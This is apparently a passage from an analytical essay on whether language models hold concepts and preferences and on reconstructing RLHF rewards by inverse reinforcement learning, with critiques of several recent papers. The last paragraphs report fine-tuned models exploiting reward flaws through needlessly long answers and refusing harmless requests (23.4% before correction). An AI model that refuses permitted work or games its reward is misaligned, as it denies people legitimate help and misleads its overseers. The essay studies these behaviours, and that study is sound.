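The argument so far assumes that having a concept of a kayak takes more than being able to use the word. Two philosophers gave well-known reasons to doubt this. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Hilary Putnam said he knew nothing that distinguished elms from beeches. Yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, because he used the word in the same way as the people in his community who could tell the trees apart. Putnam called this the *division of linguistic labour*.

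Tyler Burge extended the idea from words to thoughts in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979). A patient has had arthritis in his wrists for years and believes many true things about it. He tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the patient accepts this. Burge argues that the patient's mistaken belief was about arthritis, since otherwise the doctor wouldn't have been correcting it. Suppose the same man, with the same history and bodily states, lived in a community where doctors also used "arthritis" for pains in the thigh. His belief would then be true, and it would be about a different condition. The content of his thought therefore depends partly on how other people use the word.

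If Burge is right, people can also want things that they couldn't recognise. Suppose Putnam orders an elm table and refuses a beech one. He would treat the two trees alike if he saw them without labels, so his partition puts them in the same class. But it separates the words "elm" and "beech", and other speakers connect each word to its tree, so his preference for elm can be a preference under his own description. Likewise, if the ship's surgeon had known about ascorbic acid and told the sick sailor it would cure him, the sailor could have wanted "ascorbic acid" without learning any chemistry.

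This weakens the word-association objection. Most people also learned much of what they know about elms by hearing or reading about them. If a few secondhand descriptions are enough for a person to have a concept of elms, then learning about kayaks from text doesn't by itself prevent a language model from having a concept of kayaks.

But deference involves more than repeating a word. Putnam intends to use "elm" as the experts do, and Burge's patient takes the doctor's explanation to bear on what he himself believed. The observer is trying to find out, among other things, whether a language model has such intentions, so an argument that assumes them would be circular.

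In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald discuss how a language model's text could have meaning even if the model has no intentions of its own. A photocopier's output is meaningful because a person wrote the original. Lederman and Mahowald argue that even new sentences from a language model could inherit their meaning from human text. On this view, "kayak" in a model's answer refers to kayaks, just as it does in a library book, whether or not the model wants one. Showing that a model's words refer to kayaks therefore doesn't show that it prefers kayaks to anything else.

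Lederman and Mahowald think this view has difficulty explaining cases where a model uses a new name for a new thing. If the model coined a word for a pattern in some data, no earlier human use of the word could supply its reference. One explanation is that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions of its own. *Interpretationists* in the philosophy of mind hold that a system has such attitudes if and only if assuming it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald point out that even very simple creatures could pass this test, and that passing it wouldn't require consciousness.

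For an interpretationist, the experiments on incentives matter more than the coherence of the ranking. The assumption that a model wants to save people of one nationality more than another predicts its answers to forced choices, but not any difference in the essays it writes for their benefit. The narrower assumption that the model tends to pick certain phrases when asked to choose explains both results at least as well.

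Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein reach a similarly divided conclusion in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). They assess language models against several philosophical theories of representation, including informational and functional ones, and argue that models have internal states that represent the world. They consider it an open question whether models also have dispositions to act that are stable enough for beliefs and desires. If they are right, a model might well have a concept of a kayak, but it would be doubtful whether the model could prefer the kayak.

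Invented words are a problem for the appeal to deference, because there are no other speakers to give them a meaning. If asked whether he preferred elm or tarvish, Putnam would probably say he didn't know what tarvish was, and if he chose one anyway, his choice wouldn't be about any particular wood. A model that confidently explains "entermolecule chemistry" uses the term just as it would use a real one. Its use of "kayak" could still depend on human speakers, but fluent use of a word isn't evidence of this.

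An observer could test for deference more directly by correcting the model. When Burge's patient learns what arthritis is, he gives up one belief but is still thinking about arthritis. If a model ranks an outcome highly because it has misunderstood a word, a correction should likewise change that outcome's rank and leave the other outcomes in the same order. The observer should also try false corrections from people with no authority. A speaker who defers to experts wouldn't believe a passer-by who said that a kayak is a kind of soup. If a model ranked the kayak among the soups whenever a prompt told it to, its ranking would depend on whoever wrote the prompt and not on how the community uses the word.

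## Reconstructing the reward behind a trained language model

An observer can study how training changed what a language model writes, instead of asking the model to rank outcomes. Developers often fine-tune a model by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a separate program called a *reward model* scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the reward model has learned from people's judgements of which answers are better. Outsiders rarely see the reward model, but if they can sample answers from both the fine-tuned model and the *baseline*, the model before this fine-tuning, they can use IRL to look for a reward that accounts for the difference.

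### Fitting a reward to the difference

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested this approach where they knew the true reward. They fine-tuned two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, using a reward model that penalised toxic (abusive or obscene) text. Their reconstructed reward is a weighted sum of the numbers the baseline uses to represent a sentence. They adjusted the weights so that non-toxic sentences scored higher than toxic ones, with a heavier penalty for ranking a pair in the wrong order.

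They used 1,500 online comments from the Jigsaw collection for this and tested the result on 500 more, half of them toxic. They report that the reconstructed rewards classified 84.15% of sentences correctly for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger, but their breakdown of the errors implies lower accuracy. For the smaller model, the reconstruction recognised 50% of toxic sentences and 99.2% of non-toxic ones, which averages 74.6%. For the larger model, the figures were 95.2% and 74.0%, which average 84.6%.

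Accuracy is also the wrong measure of success here, because it compares the reconstruction with human labels and not with the reward that trained the model. For the larger model, the reconstruction agreed with the true reward model on only 72.0% of the test sentences. On 14.6% of all test sentences, the reconstruction was right about toxicity and the true reward model made mistakes that a perfect reconstruction would have copied.

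The main experiment also seems to have used Jigsaw's labelled comments as training examples, with toxic comments in place of the baseline's outputs and non-toxic ones in place of the fine-tuned model's. Any method that learns from sentences sorted by toxicity should learn to detect toxicity, whatever the fine-tuned model does. Fine-tuning had barely changed the larger model, lowering its measured probability of producing toxic text only from 23.65% to 22.16%, yet its reconstructed reward was more accurate than the smaller model's.

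Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, used models' actual outputs. They fine-tuned four small models with a public toxicity classifier as the reward, then gave each baseline and its fine-tuned version prompts likely to provoke abuse. This produced 20,000 pairs of answers for each model, and the researchers treated the fine-tuned version's answer as the preferred one. Their method adds a correction learned only from *failures*, the pairs that the reconstructed reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. The correction has to separate the two answers more sharply.

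They prove that this stricter demand leaves fewer rewards that fit. But it may rule out the true reward, because a fine-tuned model's answer is sometimes just as toxic as the baseline's. They acknowledge that the method can mistake a close case for an error.

They used F1 and AUC to measure how well each reconstruction sorted answers. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms, and AUC is the chance that the reconstruction scores a random answer of the preferred kind above a random one of the other kind. They also used STARC, which compares the reconstruction with the true reward. It shifts each set of scores to average zero, rescales it so that the absolute values add up to 1, and sums the absolute differences between the two sets. The result ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for the worst possible match. The table shows results for one of the four models.

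| Method | F1 | AUC | Distance from the true reward (STARC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight on failures, found from the reconstruction's own scores | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |
| Extra weight on failures, found using the true labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |

The reconstruction that sorted answers best was further from the true reward than the one from standard IRL, although the paper's text claims the opposite. The researchers also fine-tuned a baseline again with a reconstructed reward. About 6% of its outputs were then toxic, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the true reward. A reconstruction can therefore help make a model less toxic even if it doesn't accurately describe the original reward.

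Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, don't need labels at this stage. They give a network one answer from the fine-tuned model and four from the baseline, all to the same prompt x, and train it to pick out the fine-tuned model's answer. If R(x, y) is the network's score for answer y, the probability that it picks answer yᵢ is

exp(R(x, yᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(R(x, yⱼ)).

The researchers fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama 2 with each of five known reward models, then reconstructed each reward from 50,000 comparisons. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89, and they ranked pairs of answers the same way 83.8% to 87.8% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned the same Llama 2 model with each reconstructed reward. GPT-4, acting as judge, chose the new model's answers over the original fine-tuned model's 45.8% to 49.2% of the time, where 50%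 would indicate no overall preference.

This is the strongest of the three results because the researchers compared the reconstruction with the reward that had trained the model. An outside auditor couldn't make that comparison and would know only how well the reconstruction fits the model's behaviour.

### Why a perfect fit shows little

RLHF usually penalises the model for departing from the baseline, so that it doesn't forget how to write sensibly. For a prompt x, training tries to find the policy π that maximises

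Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)],

where both sums run over the possible answers y. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the baseline π₀, which de Blanc also used to compare models, and β sets how heavily it counts.

Now take any policy π* that gives positive probability only to answers the baseline could also give, and define a reward from it:

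r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)].

When we substitute this reward, the terms in π₀ cancel, leaving

−β Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x)/π*(y|x)].

This is −β times the divergence of π from π*, so it is 0 when π equals π* and negative otherwise. The policy π* is therefore the best policy for this reward. The derivation assumes nothing else about π*, so every model has some reward that fits it, just as a gatherer that walked in circles would.

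Adding a term that depends only on the prompt to the reward does not change the model's behaviour, because it changes every policy's total reward by the same amount. Beigi and colleagues show that, for a fixed β, no other change to the reward leaves the behaviour the same. When a whole answer counts as a single action, potential shaping reduces to adding such a term. If β is unknown, the scale of the reward cannot be determined either, as was the case with an unknown λ.

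Suppose a baseline completes "The neighbour is" with "horrible" half the time and "pleasant" the other half. After fine-tuning, it writes "horrible" 10% of the time and "pleasant" 90%. If β is 1, the formula gives "horrible" a reward of log(0.1/0.5) = −1.609 and "pleasant" a reward of log(0.9/0.5) = 0.588. The table compares three policies under this reward.

| How often the model writes "pleasant" | Average reward | Penalty | Total |
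|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.511 | 0 | −0.511 |
| 90% | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.588 | 0.693 | −0.105 |

The fine-tuned model's behaviour fits this reward exactly. If a programming error had instead made the model write "horrible" 90% of the time, the formula would have swapped the two rewards.

A reward explains something only if it could have failed to fit. Suppose the observer proposes that fine-tuning gave every insult the same penalty. In the example, fine-tuning multiplied the odds of "pleasant" against "horrible" by 9. If the baseline model answers another prompt with an insult 80% of the time, then under this proposal the fine-tuned model should answer it politely 69% of the time. If such predictions hold for hundreds of new prompts, the observer has found a real regularity. The log-ratio reward gives no prediction for a prompt until the observer has seen how the fine-tuned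 model answers it.

### Toxicity or particular words

"Toxicity" is the observer's label. Even if a toxicity score predicts the change on new prompts, the model may be responding to particular words that went with toxicity in training, much as the coin network learned to run right instead of seeking the coin.

A smaller demonstration by Joselowitz and colleagues shows how easily this could happen. They fine-tuned a model to complete sentences of the form "The {entity} is {adjective}", with a reward of about 0.5 for an adjective on one list and about −0.5 for an adjective on a list of toxic ones. Before training, 151 of 500 completions used a toxic adjective from the list, and afterwards none did. IRL produced a reward that separated the two kinds of sentence fairly well, with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90. The true reward was a program that only looked up words, so it would not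 have penalised an insult made of unlisted words, yet they conclude that the reward IRL produced aligns closely with human preferences.

Patel and colleagues describe sentences using numbers from a language program separate from the fine-tuned model they are studying. Their reconstructed reward can therefore depend on distinctions that this model doesn't make.

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) choose the terms of the reward in advance. They ask language models what someone would say about, for instance, a friend's cake, given that person's honest rating in stars. The researchers assume that a speaker cares about being informative, being kind, and how the balance between the two appears to the listener, and they estimate a weight for each. They also ask each model which descriptions fit which ratings, so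 the calculation uses the model's own understanding of the words. When they told models to be kind or informative, the weights shifted as expected. However, the method can't discover a consideration that the researchers left out.

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that log-ratio rewards can depend on wording. It compares two ways of turning the same language model into a reward model, both trained on the same pairs of chosen and rejected answers. An *implicit* reward model scores an answer by the log-ratio formula, while an *explicit* one calculates a score from the model's internal representation of the answer.

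In one experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four answers that agreed and marked them as chosen, then wrote four that disagreed and marked them as rejected. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models still ranked them all correctly, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. The implicit models almost always preferred the paraphrases that disagreed, whereas guessing would have favoured them half the time.

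Razin and colleagues trace this to how training changes the probabilities of individual words. If training makes "Yes" more likely at the start of an answer, the extra probability has to come from other words. "Sure" was a likely alternative, so it may become less likely even though it means the same thing.

The difference was smaller in more realistic tests with six models. After training on general conversations, the implicit models ranked 60.2% of paraphrased or translated pairs correctly, and the explicit models 66.5%. But on mathematics and computer code, the implicit models did better, with 72.0% compared with 62.1%. Dependence on wording therefore explains only part of the difference between the two kinds.

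These implicit models learned from fixed pairs of answers. A model trained by reinforcement learning writes its own answers, so if it happens to write "Sure", the reward model can reward that too. The problem with wording may therefore be less severe for such a model. Still, an observer who saw "Yes, I agree" become more likely in the experiment and concluded that the model now preferred agreeing would have been wrong about nearly all the paraphrases.

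Joselowitz, Beigi and their colleagues reconstruct rewards as explicit reward models. Such a reward model could score paraphrases consistently even if the fine-tuned language model assigned them inconsistent probabilities. An observer might then credit the language model with a concept that only the reward model has.

### Tests that separate the two

The log-ratio formula can be used to test whether the reward depends only on how toxic an answer is. If it does, fine-tuning should change the probabilities of equally toxic answers to the same prompt by the same factor, however they are worded. Suppose the baseline model can complete "The neighbour is" in three ways, and fine-tuning makes any answer it penalises nine times less likely relative to the others.

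| Answer | Baseline | If the model avoids insults | If the model avoids the word "horrible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "horrible" | 40% | 8.0% | 6.9% |
| "a waste of oxygen" | 10% | 2.0% | 15.5% |
| "pleasant" | 50% | 90.0% | 77.6% |

Counting only how often the model wrote "horrible" would hardly distinguish the two, but the other insult separates them clearly. Harmless sentences containing the word provide a further check, because a model that avoids insults should be as willing as before to write "The weather is horrible", while a model that avoids the word should be less willing.

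An observer who knows both models' probabilities can calculate the ratio for any sentence, including ones that neither model is likely to write. This can reveal distinctions that don't appear in sampled answers. Razin and colleagues trained implicit reward models to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The models distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time on new networks, but never generated a correct route.

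Joselowitz and colleagues tested the reconstructed rewards on ten rewritten comments, but did not test the fine-tuned models on them. Their paraphrases of abusive comments kept the swear words, and they made polite comments toxic by adding swear words, so the toxicity label and the swear words changed together. The results were also mixed. When they removed an insult from a comment, the true reward rose from 1.28 to 4.13, but the smaller model's reconstructed reward rose only from 1.37 to 1.39. The larger model's rose from −8.74 to −2.27, which is still negative although the comment was now harmless. When they rewrote two polite comments abusively, the smaller model's reconstructed rewards fell to 1.77 and 0.77 but stayed positive, contrary to the paper's claim that adding toxic words leads to negative rewards.

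Patel and colleagues trained reconstructions on one kind of toxicity and tested them on others. Threats had the least in common with the other kinds, and they are a useful test because someone can write a threat in ordinary words. In a separate comparison on new comments, the failure-aware method was right about 496 obscene comments that standard IRL got wrong, and the reverse was true of 89. For threats, the numbers were 31 and 24. The failure-aware method gained most where obvious words were available, though there were too few threats to conclude much. This comparison tests reconstructed rewards, so it doesn't show which cues the fine-tuned model uses.

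Even a model that passed every test of wording might rely on a long list of cues. To check, researchers could look for activity inside the fine-tuned model that tracks toxicity, as they could for coins in the coin network, using some sentences that are toxic but contain no swearing and others that contain swearing but are harmless. If suppressing that activity made the model write insults of every kind, but didn't increase swearing in harmless sentences, that would be good evidence that the model had been avoiding toxicity itself.

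Beigi and colleagues look inside the network that serves as their reconstructed reward, not inside the fine-tuned model. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a program that breaks the network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each active feature raises or lowers the score. The researchers looked for features unusually active in answers already known to exploit flaws in the true reward. They found 22 features linked to needlessly long answers and 19 linked to excessive caution, and had GPT-4o name each feature based on the text that activated it most. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 known examples of a flaw, so it is poorly suited to finding flaws that nobody has noticed.

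They then fine-tuned the model again with a penalty on these features. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, so the features are useful for changing the model's behaviour. But this doesn't show why the model had refused. It may have judged the requests dangerous, or reacted to words that accompanied refusals in training. A penalty on refusals could have reduced them in either case.
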